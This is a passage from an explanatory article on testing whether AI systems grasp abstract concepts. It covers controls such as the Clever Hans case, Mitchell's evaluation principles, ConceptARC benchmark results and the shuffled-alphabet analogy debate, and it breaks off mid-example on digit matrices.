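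Approximate retrieval is much harder to test for than contamination, because nobody has said how similar two problems must be before solving one counts as retrieving the other. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she does not know how to talk about transfer to new problems when a model has trained on nearly everything written about a field. Open problems at least rule out memorized answers, since there is no existing solution to copy. By July 2026 an AI model had solved the unit distance problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by combining two areas of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. Mitchell considers a successful combination of that kind creative.

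### Assuming that one success implies the rest

Evaluators also bring their own expectations. In her essay, Mitchell describes photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling, and viewers automatically see all three as happy. The baby probably is happy, but the monkey's expression signals terror, and the robot's smile is a programmed response to a human face.

Observers make a similar inference when they assume that a system that recognizes one barrier will recognize the others, as a person would. Odouard and Mitchell consider this habit especially troublesome when the system is opaque and may be using shortcuts. An evaluator who takes the general ability for granted has no reason to look for a shortcut, and can't discover the mistake by inspecting the system's workings.

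Someone who passes the bar exam can usually do many other things that lawyers do, because in people these abilities tend to develop together. A language model may pass the exam without those other abilities. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) objects to the common practice of treating high scores on human tests of intelligence or personality as strong evidence of humanlike characteristics.

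### Clever Hans and the helpful triangle

Psychologists who study animals and babies are also tempted to take right answers as evidence of understanding, and they have developed ways of resisting this. Their best-known case is Clever Hans, a German horse who became famous in 1904 for seeming to solve arithmetic problems, read clocks and identify composers. He answered by tapping a hoof, so he would tap 26 times when asked for 14 plus 12.

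Observers first suspected that the trainer was signalling the answers to the horse, Hans. But Hans also succeeded when the trainer was absent, and an official German study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The test had ruled out only fraud by the trainer, but many experts took this as evidence that the horse could think like a person.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tried further controls, and by 1907 he had worked out how Hans did it. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. Both failures would be expected if Hans was watching people to find out when to stop tapping, rather than adding. The cues were involuntary, and Hans could still read them when Pfungst tried to suppress them. Mitchell describes them as facial expressions, while *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* mentions head jerks and body orientation,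 and adds that some cues came from the audience.

Unintended cues remain a risk a century later. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) describes reviewing a study in which the same experimenter set out the choices, watched the animal choose and recorded the result. The animals did well, but the experimenter might have unintentionally cued them.

Pfungst removed something that the supposed ability did not need and checked whether the success disappeared. AI researchers can also remove something that the ability does need and see whether the system still succeeds. Training a network on RAVEN's answer choices without the matrices and making the Winograd sentences meaningless were both controls of this kind. Mitchell gives another example in the interview with Quanta Magazine. An AI system seemed to be good at reasoning about diagrams in scientific papers,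 until researchers found that it could still answer the questions without being shown the diagrams.

One round of controls is seldom enough, as a long dispute about babies illustrates. In 2007 J. K. Hamlin and two colleagues showed infants a wooden circle with plastic eyes that repeatedly failed to climb a hill. In one scene a helper pushed it to the top, and in another a hinderer pushed it down. Most infants aged six and ten months then reached for the helper. To test whether infants simply liked upward movement, the experimenters replaced the climber with an eyeless block that never moved by itself. Infants then chose the two pushers equally often. The experimenters concluded that babies judge individuals by how they treat others.

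Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. Perhaps the infants liked bouncing and chose whichever character they associated with it. To separate the explanations, Scarf's team tested three groups of 16 infants. When the climber bounced only at the top, after receiving help, 12 chose the helper. When it bounced only at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, 12 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, the infants split eight to eight. If the infants had been judging helpfulness, most should have chosen the helper in all three groups.

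Hamlin replied that the new videos had changed more than the bouncing. Her climber's eyes pointed up the hill, whereas the eyes of Scarf's climber were loose and often pointed down, so infants may not have realized that it wanted to reach the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, showed each team's videos to 24 infants. Twenty infants chose the helper after her videos, but only nine did after Scarf's. The climber bounced at the top in both versions, so bouncing alone could not account for the difference.

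Both sides were explaining a preference that other laboratories had trouble finding. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of the 32 infants chose the helper. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), a joint replication by 37 laboratories, found no significant difference between how often infants chose the helper and the hinderer. Mitchell calls this a strong negative result for the original hypothesis. The question remains open, because *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* later reported a preference using a scene with a ball. It measured where infants looked, which may be more sensitive than measuring what they reach for.

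The dispute is relevant to AI testing in two ways. First, Scarf's videos may have removed a cue that infants needed, and altering a puzzle can also make it harder for reasons unrelated to the concept. Second, researchers debated the cause of a result for years before enough of them had checked that it was reliable. Rerunning a test is far easier with a language model than with a baby, provided the company still offers the same version.

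### Mitchell's six principles

Mitchell used both cases in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, her 2025 lecture at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. She proposed six principles for evaluating cognitive abilities in machines:

1. **Be aware of your own anthropomorphic biases.** The Eliza effect is one of them.
2. **Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and run controls.** Mitchell considers this perhaps the most important principle, and says AI evaluators largely ignore it.
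3. **Vary the test items.** If a change would not trouble a person who had the ability, it should not trouble the system.
4. **Be curious about mechanisms.** Many young children can count aloud before they know that the words stand for quantities, and psychologists discovered this through behavioural experiments, without examining the children's brains.
5. **Distinguish performance from competence.** In a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, small language models assigned probabilities to sentences in a way that reflected grammar, yet did badly when asked to judge whether sentences were grammatical.
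6. **Analyse failures, and publish negative results.** GPT-4, for example, made more mistakes when the correct answer was an improbable piece of text than when an equivalent task had a more probable answer, which is a trace of its training to predict text.

The fifth principle keeps evaluators from failing a system unfairly, and the second mostly keeps them from being too impressed by it. Mitchell thinks the field's incentives work against all six principles, because conference reviewers often dismiss replications and small extensions of earlier work as "incremental". She told Quanta Magazine that her computer science department never offered a course in experimental methods.

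### How much ten right answers are worth

The strength of the evidence from varied problems depends on how well a rival explanation predicts the same success. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. Suppose a system passes ten variations on a concept, and there are only two possible explanations. If it understands the concept, it passes every variation. If it uses a shortcut, it passes each one with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the ten passes are under the two explanations:

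P(ten passes | understanding) / P(ten passes | shortcut) = 1 / 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 165

An evaluator applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the prior odds by this ratio. If the evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the system understands the concept, the prior odds are 1 to 9. After ten passes the odds are about 18 to 1, or a probability of 95%.

The calculation multiplies ten chances of 0.6, which is correct only if the shortcut's success on each variation is independent of its success on the others. Variations on one concept, often written by the same designer, are seldom independent in this way. The next table assumes that the variations fall into groups, and that the shortcut either passes every variation in a group or fails them all.

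| Grouping of the ten variations | Chance that the shortcut passes all ten | Likelihood ratio | Probability of understanding, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent variations | 0.006 | 165 | 95% |
| Five pairs | 0.078 | 13 | 59% |
| Two groups of five | 0.36 | 2.8 | 24% |
| One group of ten | 0.6 | 1.7 | 16% |

The shortcut's average accuracy is 60% in every row, so an evaluator who knew only that average could not tell which row applied. The ratio also depends on the other assumptions. If a system that understands the concept fails on one variation in twenty, ten independent passes give a ratio of 99, and a single failure among the ten reduces it to about 8. If the rival explanation is contamination and the system has memorized all the answers, the ratio is close to 1, and the ten passes provide almost no evidence of understanding over memorization.

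The numerical shortcut for the stripe task keeps the first number other than 0 and erases the rest. If the designer gives every stripe in a grid its own colour, this shortcut passes all ten variations, however much the colours and positions change. Ten more grids of the same kind would not help distinguish the two explanations. A grid with two red stripes, one above the other, would distinguish them, because the correct answer keeps only the upper stripe and the shortcut keeps both.

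## Varying one concept across many problems

Odouard and Mitchell tried their method on three programs that already solved some problems about a concept. They wanted to know whether these programs could also solve new problems about it that people would probably find easy.

### Sameness and progression in RAVEN

Two of the programs, the Multi-scale Relation Network (MRNet) and the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), were neural networks for solving RAVEN matrices. After training on 30,000 RAVEN problems, MRNet solved 73% of 10,000 held-out problems and SCL solved 89%.

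Odouard and Mitchell then wrote new problems by hand around two concepts that the training problems had included. In a typical Sameness problem, one or more attributes stay constant along each row, such as the shape, size, shade or number of the objects. In a Progression problem, one or more attributes increase or decrease along each row. Both networks did much worse on these variations:

| Network | RAVEN test problems (10,000) | Sameness variations (210) | Progression variations (80) |
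|---|---|---|---|
| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

In one Sameness problem that both networks solved, the shade stays constant along each row, so if the first two figures in the bottom row are dark grey, the missing figure must be dark grey too. In another problem, which both networks missed, every figure is a shape with a smaller shape of the same kind inside it. A triangle might contain a smaller triangle, for example. The solver has to choose the candidate whose inner and outer shapes match.

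A person who understands "same" can probably solve both problems. The first requires comparing neighbouring figures in a row, which is also how RAVEN's generator applied its rules, whereas the second requires comparing two parts of a single figure. A network that had only learned to compare figures along a row could do well on RAVEN's own test and still fail the second problem. This cannot be the whole explanation, however, because both networks also missed a problem in which the number and shape of the objects stay constant along each row.

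The Progression problems show a similar pattern. Both networks solved a problem in which a single figure gains sides along the row. When the same rule applied to several objects in different positions, SCL still found the answer but MRNet did not. Neither network solved a problem in which the number of objects changes along the row.

Guessing would give only 12.5%, so the networks had clearly learned something that carried over to the variations. But their scores on the held-out test did not show how much worse they would do on the variations. It is harder to say how much of the drop was due to a weak grasp of the concepts. Odouard and Mitchell designed the variations to be fairly easy for people but did not test any people on them, so some of the new problems may have been harder.

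### Top, bottom and boundary in ARC

The third program had come second in a 2020 ARC competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. It solved 19% of the hidden tasks, with three guesses allowed per task. Odouard and Mitchell looked through published tasks that it had solved and asked which concepts a person might have used. For example, one task is to give the colour of the topmost stripe, and another is to move every object to a red boundary.

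The researchers wrote 14 variations on "top" and "bottom", such as extracting the topmost object or moving an object below a stripe. They also wrote 12 variations on "boundary", such as extracting the horizontal stripe that reaches a vertical blue boundary. The program solved four of the "top" and "bottom" tasks (29%) and one of the "boundary" tasks (8%).

Odouard and Mitchell present these figures only to illustrate the method, because there were so few variations. A program that could solve 19% of all possible boundary tasks would solve one or none of a random twelve about 30% of the time. The 8% score is therefore weak evidence that the program was worse with boundaries than with other concepts.

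### How ConceptARC was built

A year later Moskvichev and colleagues published ConceptARC, a much larger set of variations. They chose 16 concepts that were central to at least one of Chollet's published tasks, and made ten new tasks by hand for each. Every task has three test grids, so there are 30 test grids per concept and 480 in total. They made the tasks easier than Chollet's because many of his are difficult even for people, and a test that nearly every program fails can hide differences between programs.

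Three tasks from the Same and Different group show how much the problems vary. In the first, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In the second, it keeps only the lines that have the same orientation. In the third, a grey line divides the grid in half, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they differ. A program that could compare only shapes would probably pass the first task and fail the other two.

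This variety is the main protection against shortcuts. Moskvichev and colleagues admit that a few tasks allow them. In some, for example, the correct answer is an exact copy of the test grid, which a program might produce by default. But they think it highly unlikely that a program could solve most of the tasks in a group with shortcuts. A few other tasks have more than one reasonable answer.

To measure human performance, the researchers recruited 482 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two platforms that pay people for online work. Most participants received 17 tasks in a session of about 45 minutes. They saw the grids as coloured pictures. Each task had three test grids, but participants were given only one of them and had three attempts to produce the answer. After a correct answer, they described their solution in words.

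The first two tasks were for practice. Three others were "minimal" tasks, the simplest examples of a concept that the designers could create, included to check whether participants were paying attention. Pretending to fail a problem was always quicker than trying to solve it, so inattentive participants could have distorted the results. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 55 people who gave empty or nonsensical explanations and another 12 who failed at least two minimal tasks. That left 415 people, usually 8 to 14 of whom attempted each test grid.

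### People, search programs and GPT-4

Moskvichev and colleagues tested three machine solvers on the same grids, again allowing three guesses per grid. Two were the winner and the runner-up of the Kaggle competition. These programs contain hand-written grid operations, such as rotating a grid or extracting its largest object, and search for a sequence that turns every demonstration input into its output. The winner has 142 operations and the runner-up 50. The third solver was GPT-4, which received the grids as rows of numbers. The table gives the percentage of test grids solved for each concept.

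| Concept | People | Kaggle winner | Kaggle runner-up | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and Below | 90 | 70 | 33 | 23 |
| Center | 94 | 50 | 20 | 33 |
| Clean Up | 97 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Complete Shape | 85 | 47 | 30 | 23 |
| Copy | 94 | 23 | 27 | 23 |
| Count | 88 | 60 | 40 | 13 |
| Extend To Boundary | 93 | 77 | 47 | 7 |
| Extract Objects | 86 | 43 | 43 | 3 |
| Filled and Not Filled | 96 | 73 | 43 | 17 |
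| Horizontal and Vertical | 91 | 43 | 10 | 27 |
| Inside and Outside | 91 | 57 | 10 | 10 |
| Move To Boundary | 91 | 37 | 30 | 20 |
| Order | 83 | 27 | 23 | 27 |
| Same and Different | 88 | 53 | 17 | 17 |
| Top and Bottom 2D | 95 | 60 | 57 | 23 |
| Top and Bottom 3D | 93 | 50 | 3 | 20 |
| Average | 91 | 51 | 28 | 19 |

People outscored the programs on every concept, with scores between 83% and 97%. The programs' scores varied much more. The runner-up solved 57% of the grids for Top and Bottom 2D, which concerns objects higher or lower in the grid, but only 3% for Top and Bottom 3D, where one object lies on top of another and partly hides it. A single average across all concepts would have hidden this difference.

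The winning program and the runner-up had solved 21% and 19% of the hidden ARC tasks, but their averages on the easier ConceptARC tasks were 23 percentage points apart.

The runner-up is the program that solved only one of the 12 boundary variations (8%) in 2022. On ConceptARC it solved 47% of the grids for Extend To Boundary and 30% for Move To Boundary, both above its average. Either the new tasks were easier or the earlier result was partly bad luck. Either way, the 8% score was a poor guide to how the program handled boundaries in general.

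Mistakes can reveal a partial grasp of a concept, which accuracy does not measure. When Moskvichev and colleagues examined a sample of people's wrong answers, they found careless slips, signs of giving up, and many near misses. In one Copy task, a participant correctly copied an object into a blue rectangle but deleted the original. The winning program's answer to the same grid showed no sign of copying, as expected, because the program searches only for operations that fit the demonstrations and nobody designed it to represent concepts.

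GPT-4's low score was partly due to the prompt. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) gave it fuller instructions and a solved example, and its average score rose to 33%. With the simple prompt, the average had been 19% or 25%, depending on a setting that controls the randomness of its answers. On Top and Bottom 2D, its score rose from 23% to 60%. GPT-4's grasp of "top" had presumably not changed, so the earlier score had underestimated what it could do.

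Mitchell and colleagues also tested GPT-4V, a version that accepts images, because people had seen pictures and GPT-4 had seen only numbers. GPT-4V solved at most 25% of the 48 minimal test grids, while the text version solved up to 69% and people solved 95%. To get credit, GPT-4V only had to describe the right grid in words, even if its rule was wrong.

These results are now out of date. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, found that o3 solved 77% of ConceptARC's test grids on its first attempt when given them as text. People solved 73% on their first attempt and 91% when allowed three. The best models had therefore matched people's accuracy on the text version, but the rules they stated often relied on something other than the intended concept.

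### Generating a hundred tasks per concept

Ten tasks are a small sample of what someone can do with a concept, but making tasks by hand is slow. Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that software could produce interesting and diverse variations unless it already understood the concept. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *ConceptARC at Scale* by having people put their own understanding of each concept into the rules that a generator follows, so the generator does not need to understand the concept itself.

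The generator builds every task from a layout, a selector and an action. The layout sets which objects appear in the input grid and how they are arranged. The selector picks out the objects or regions that will change, and the action changes them. For example, one layout has a hollow yellow rectangle with single red cells around it. With a selector for objects inside the rectangle and an action that turns them green, this layout becomes a task about Inside and Outside. If the selector instead picks objects above a reference object, the task is about Above and Below.

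Each concept restricts which parts can go together. Inside and Outside mainly restrict the selector, because containment has to determine what changes. Count restricts the action, because the answer has to display a number. The generator checks that the parts are compatible, so a selector that needs a container is never paired with a layout that lacks one. Once it has combined three parts, it can produce any number of examples of the same task.

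Mondorf and colleagues used the generator to create ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 new tasks, 100 for each of the original 16 concepts. Every task has three demonstrations and ten test grids. A research assistant checked all the tasks and found that 6.2% either applied their rule inconsistently or had demonstrations that fitted more than one rule. The team corrected these and also revised the only four faulty tasks found in a second check. An annotator who did not know the intended concepts picked the right one from the list of 16 for 96.75% of the tasks.

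### Strong on position, weak on comparison

The team tested eight open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. They chose open-weight models so that others could reproduce the results, and because they are concerned about researchers' growing reliance on proprietary models. Each model had one attempt at each grid, and the team averaged its scores over three runs. Qwen3.5-27B scored highest with 63.48%, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.00%.

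The study did not include the leading proprietary systems, so these scores are weak evidence of how those systems would perform. The scores may also soon be out of date, since Qwen3-32B, an earlier and slightly larger model from the same family as the winner, scored only 10.50%.

The next table shows how Qwen3.5-27B did on some of the concepts, in per cent, on both the original tasks and the new ones.

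| Concept | Original ConceptARC | ConceptARC-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Center | 98 | 83 |
| Extend To Boundary | 94 | 81 |
| Complete Shape | 79 | 77 |
| Above and Below | 93 | 73 |
| Order | 73 | 40 |
| Same and Different | 96 | 36 |
| Count | 91 | 33 |
| Average of all 16 | 87 | 63 |

On the new tasks, the model did well where the answer depends on position and poorly where it has to compare or count. Mondorf and colleagues explain that Order tasks often require ranking objects by height, width or number of cells. Same and Different tasks commonly require comparing the objects' shapes, colours or internal structure. A very different kind of solver, described in the 2025 paper *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, scored 20.5% on the original ConceptARC and also did poorly on Count, Order, and Same and Different.

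All eight language models did worse on the new tasks, and their mean accuracy fell from 54.39% to 31.18%. Mondorf and colleagues judge the new tasks no harder than the old ones, and possibly easier. They therefore suspect contamination, because the original tasks have been online since 2023.

Contamination may well have contributed, but it does not easily explain why the drop was so uneven. All the original tasks became public together, yet Qwen3.5-27B lost only two points on Complete Shape and about 60 on Same and Different. Differences in how the two sets present a concept probably matter too. For Count, Mondorf and colleagues note that the original tasks usually require a separate bar whose length gives the number, while the new ones require the bar to be drawn over the input grid. A model could count correctly in both sets and fail only the new tasks because it drew the bar wrongly. Human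 scores on the new tasks would help show whether they are harder, but the study reports none.

### Right on one grid, wrong on the next

With ten test grids per task, researchers can check whether a model applies a rule consistently. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.21% of tasks, but all ten in only 23.17%.

These figures are easier to interpret alongside two imaginary models with the same average accuracy of about 63%. The first either finds the right rule and solves all ten grids or solves none, so it would solve at least one grid in 63% of tasks and all ten in the same 63%. The second has an independent 63% chance on every grid, so it would solve at least one in almost every task but all ten in only about 1% (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). Qwen3.5-27B falls between the two. In about 70% of tasks it got some grids right and others wrong, although the same rule applies to all ten.

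Faulty tasks are unlikely to be the main reason. At least one model solved all ten grids in 68.88% of the tasks, so at least that many were fully solvable. The model may instead have found a rule that works only for some grids, like the numerical shortcut for the stripe task, which fails when two stripes share a colour. Or it may have found the right rule and made mistakes applying it. A solver that always knew the rule but had an independent 10% chance of getting each grid wrong would solve all ten grids in only 35% of tasks (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The 23% figure therefore shows that the model is unreliable, but not that it lacks the concept in the other 77% of tasks.

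### Three examples or twenty-four

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller network, VARC, which has about 18 million weights and treats each grid as an image. According to *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), VARC normally trains further on the demonstrations of each new task before it answers. Developers usually train it first on hundreds of thousands of generated examples, according to *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026). Mondorf and colleagues left out both steps and trained VARC from scratch on the demonstrations of all 1,600 tasks together. The network learned a separate list of numbers for each task to encode its rule.

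With three demonstrations per task, VARC solved 17.59% of the test grids and solved all ten in only 2% of tasks. The team used the generator to make 24 demonstrations per task and retrained the network. It then solved 77.4% of the same test grids and all ten in 58.3% of tasks, more than any of the language models.

The comparison with the language models is uneven, because they saw only three demonstrations per task. The two versions of VARC can be compared more directly, since they had the same design and faced the same test grids. The first version therefore failed because three demonstrations were too few for it to find the rules, not because it couldn't represent them.

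Yet the reviewers had judged that three examples were enough to identify each rule. They already had concepts such as "object" and "inside", and only had to work out which ones the task used. VARC began without such concepts, so its three examples could fit many rules that a person would never consider. More examples rule out more of those rules. A test with few examples therefore largely measures what the solver already knows.

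This is also why VARC's 58.3% is not better evidence of understanding than Qwen3.5-27B's 23.17%. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills from limited experience, and by that standard a solver that needs 24 examples does worse than one that needs three. VARC also has to train on a task's demonstrations before attempting the task, so its score is evidence that it can learn many separate rules, but not that it can apply a familiar concept to an unfamiliar task.

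More training examples are not always enough. *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus with Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that a plain image-processing network trained on a million examples of each ARC task still solved almost none of the test grids for many of the tasks.

### Who chooses the concepts, and how far to vary them

Every result in a concept-based evaluation depends on which concepts the designer chose. ConceptARC's 16 concepts all concern shapes on a grid, so even a perfect score would be very little evidence about whether a system understands what an inside joke or a tariff is.

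The concepts on the list also overlap. Mondorf and colleagues point out that a task about counting the objects in a container involves Inside and Outside as well as Count. They label each task with the main concept it is meant to test, but a model may fail a Count task because of Inside and Outside, so a low Count score doesn't always mean the model has trouble counting.

Designers must also decide how varied the problems should be. Problems that are too similar provide little independent evidence. Even the tasks in ConceptARC-100 share many parts, because they are all built from 20 families of layouts, 15 of selectors and 28 of actions.

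A variation can also differ so much from the original problem that failing it doesn't show that a solver missed the original rule. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues describe an ARC task whose demonstrations are all three-by-three grids. Each row has one grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row in the output. A generator called RE-ARC extends this task to grids of other widths by dividing each row into three regions. The extended rule fits every demonstration, but a solver would have little reason to infer it from them. For their own benchmark, Beger and colleagues therefore required new examples to stay close to the demonstrations.

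Even a wide range of problems may not test everything people mean by understanding. Spratley (2023), in *Unicode Analogies*, agrees with Odouard and Mitchell that deep understanding involves perceiving a concept in diverse cases, but adds that it involves using the concept too. Every ConceptARC task requires the same kind of answer, an output grid, however much the grids differ.

### A missing concept or a harder problem

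When a system solves one problem about a concept and fails another, the second may have been harder in ways unrelated to the concept. Testing people on the same problems helps, because it shows whether they also find the second one harder. But a problem that is easy for people can still be hard for a machine for reasons unrelated to the concept.

In Clean Up tasks, the solver has to remove stray cells or repair a damaged pattern. People scored 97% on these tasks in 2023, their best result on any concept. o3 did worst on this concept, solving only 47% of the grids when they were given as text, even when it could run Python code. Beger and colleagues attribute this to the size of the answer, because the solver has to reproduce the whole grid apart from the repairs. On Count tasks, where the answer is often just a short row or column, o3 scored 80% and people scored 61% on their first attempt.

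Answer size can greatly affect a solver's score even if the solver has found the right rule. Suppose it writes each cell correctly with a probability of 99.5%, independently of the others. It would get a five-cell answer right 98% of the time, but a 200-cell answer only 37% of the time. An evaluator who saw only these two scores might conclude that the solver understood counting but not cleaning up.

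Designers can reduce this problem by changing the concept and keeping everything else as similar as possible. For example, they could keep the same layout and action, such as turning certain objects green, and change only the selector. If a model reliably recolours the red objects but often fails to recolour the objects inside a rectangle, it probably has trouble with containment rather than with producing the grid. ConceptARC-100 suits such comparisons because Mondorf and colleagues recorded the layout, selector and action of every task.

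## Changing the surface of a problem and keeping the concept

Researchers can also keep the concept fixed and change features of a problem that should not matter to anyone who understands the concept. Someone who understands "next" can say which day follows Tuesday, both in the usual week and in an invented calendar that puts the days in a different order. A system that has only memorized the usual order cannot work out the answer for the invented calendar.

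*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls such altered problems counterfactual tasks, because they depart from conditions that people normally take for granted. A model should do about as well on these tasks as on the usual ones if its procedure is general, and worse if its procedure only suits the usual conditions. The paper tested GPT-4 and three other language models. They mostly scored above chance on the counterfactual tasks, but the results suggested that their ability depended at least partly on the usual conditions.

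An altered problem has the same rule as the original, which makes the two easier to compare than separate problems written about one concept, as in ConceptARC. Each ConceptARC task has its own rule, so a solver may fail one because its rule is harder. But altered problems cover less of the concept. For example, a model that can find the next letter in any alphabet may still lack the concept of being next in line for a throne.

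An alteration may also make a problem harder for everyone, so researchers need to test people on both versions. If a model's accuracy is M₀ on the originals and M₁ on the altered problems, and people's is P₀ and P₁, the model's excess loss is:

(M₀ − M₁) − (P₀ − P₁)

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 50% while people's falls from 90% to 85%, the model has an excess loss of 25 percentage points. This measure is not very informative when a solver already fails most of the original problems, because its accuracy cannot fall much further.

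### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

The best-known dispute over this design began in 2023, when Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their analogy problems. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. Their letter-string problems used six kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde |
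| Successor | abcd → abce |
| Predecessor | bcde → acde |
| Remove a redundant letter | abbcd → abcd |
| Fix the sequence | abcwe → abcde |
| Sort | adcbe → abcde |

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that similar puzzles appear on the web, so GPT-3 might have learned from them. They wrote new versions with a shuffled alphabet, which they included in the prompt. They also made the steps between letters larger. This is one of their successor problems:

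```
Alphabet:  xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

xylk  →  xylb
tnjr  →  ?
```

The first three letters stay the same, and k becomes b. In the new alphabet k is followed by w and then b, so the last letter has moved two places forward. The letter two places after r is a, so the answer is tnja. A solver that found the rule but applied it to the ordinary alphabet would answer tnjt, and one that copied the b would answer tnjb.

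GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the altered problems for four of the six kinds of change. On the other two, removing a redundant letter and sorting, it did about as well as before. Neither requires the solver to produce a letter that is missing from the string. The 121 students Hodel and West tested did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals. The original study's first author, to whom they had shown the problems before testing people, had expected people to find them much harder too.

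Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. In some problems the solver also had to adapt the rule, for example to doubled letters or a reversed string. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* first reported a sharp decline for three GPT models, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* extended the work. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over all the alphabets tested, including the ordinary one.

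| Solver | No adaptation | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

On problems with no adaptation, people's accuracy stayed roughly the same across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. The harder problems are less informative because people and models both did poorly on three adaptations even in the ordinary alphabet, and people did much worse with symbols on problems with one adaptation. GPT-3's score of 33.3% excludes those symbol problems while people's 35.8% includes them, so the two scores are not as close as they look.

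To check that the models could read the new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell asked them which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. It named the preceding letter correctly 97% of the time when the shuffle had moved one of the letters involved. It had therefore understood the instructions and could find a letter's neighbours when asked.

### The reply about counting

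*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) replied that the shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. It argues that the solver has to convert letters into positions in an unfamiliar list, and that language models are known to count badly. On this view, GPT-4 failed because of poor counting rather than an inability to reason by analogy.

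They tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run computer code. For the problem above, the code can work out that k is fourth and b is sixth, a difference of two, and then look up the letter two places after r. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems without code. With code, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from people's. The version that could run code scored 22.5% when the researchers told it not to, so the improvement came from the code. Writing out intermediate steps also helped, but not enough to match people.

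Nobody had told GPT-4 that positions mattered or that code would be useful. Its training data ended after Hodel and West had published their problems, so it could have included them. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a newly shuffled alphabet and got nearly the same result, so memorization probably doesn't explain GPT-4's success.

Accuracy varied widely between the kinds of problem. In an earlier version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) list 50 errors in 120 problems for GPT-4 with code, which is an accuracy of 58%. Their error counts imply that it solved 64 of the 80 problems about extending a sequence, successors, predecessors and redundant letters, but only 6 of the 20 sorting problems and none of the 20 about fixing a sequence.

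Many of these errors followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In one sorting problem, xklyw becomes xylkw, and the solver has to change hrqaj in the same way. Sorting by the new alphabet gives jrqah. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives haqrj. Of the 50 errors, 23 (46%) were of this kind, compared with 39% for people in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier study.

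Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim that the problems require counting. Suppose bfzt becomes bfzn in the same shuffled alphabet, and the solver has to change pdic in the same way. The solver can see from the list that n comes straight after t and s straight after c, so the answer is pdis. The solver doesn't need to know that t is ninth or c is twenty-fourth. Lewis and Mitchell add that Hofstadter's letter-string puzzles were meant to exclude arithmetic of this kind, so that they would test general analogy-making.

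### What the exchange settles

Both sides agree that these GPT models did much worse in shuffled alphabets when they had no code to run, but they disagree about what the models lacked. Lewis and Mitchell showed that GPT-4 could name a letter's neighbours, which seems to be evidence against the idea that the models failed because they had trouble counting. But when Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the interval between letters up to two places apart, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

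These results are compatible because the two tasks are different. To name the letter after t, GPT-4 is given the relation and has to find the letter. To notice that n is the letter after t, it has to work out the relation from the two letters, as the solver of an analogy also has to do from the example. It is therefore hard to treat GPT-4's weakness as a side issue, like poor eyesight, because working out how two things are related is a large part of making an analogy.

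With code, GPT-4 wrote a procedure for moving along a list that works for any order of letters, so its grasp of "two places later" was not limited to the ordinary alphabet. But it lacked a reliable way to apply the idea without a tool. GPT-4 alone and GPT-4 with code are different systems, and there is much stronger evidence that GPT-4 with code can use "successor" in a new alphabet.

Neither result supports a general conclusion about language models. Lewis and Mitchell's paper appeared in a journal under a new title, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models* (2025), which describes more accurately what they tested.

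### Moving the blank and rewording the story

Webb and colleagues had also invented digit matrices, which are text versions of Raven's puzzles. In the simplest kind, each row repeats one digit. The missing digit was always at the bottom right, so Lewis and Mitchell put it in random positions, as in the second matrix here:

```
Original            Blank moved

[2] [2] [2]         [2] [2] [2]
[5] [5] [5]         [5] [ ] [5]
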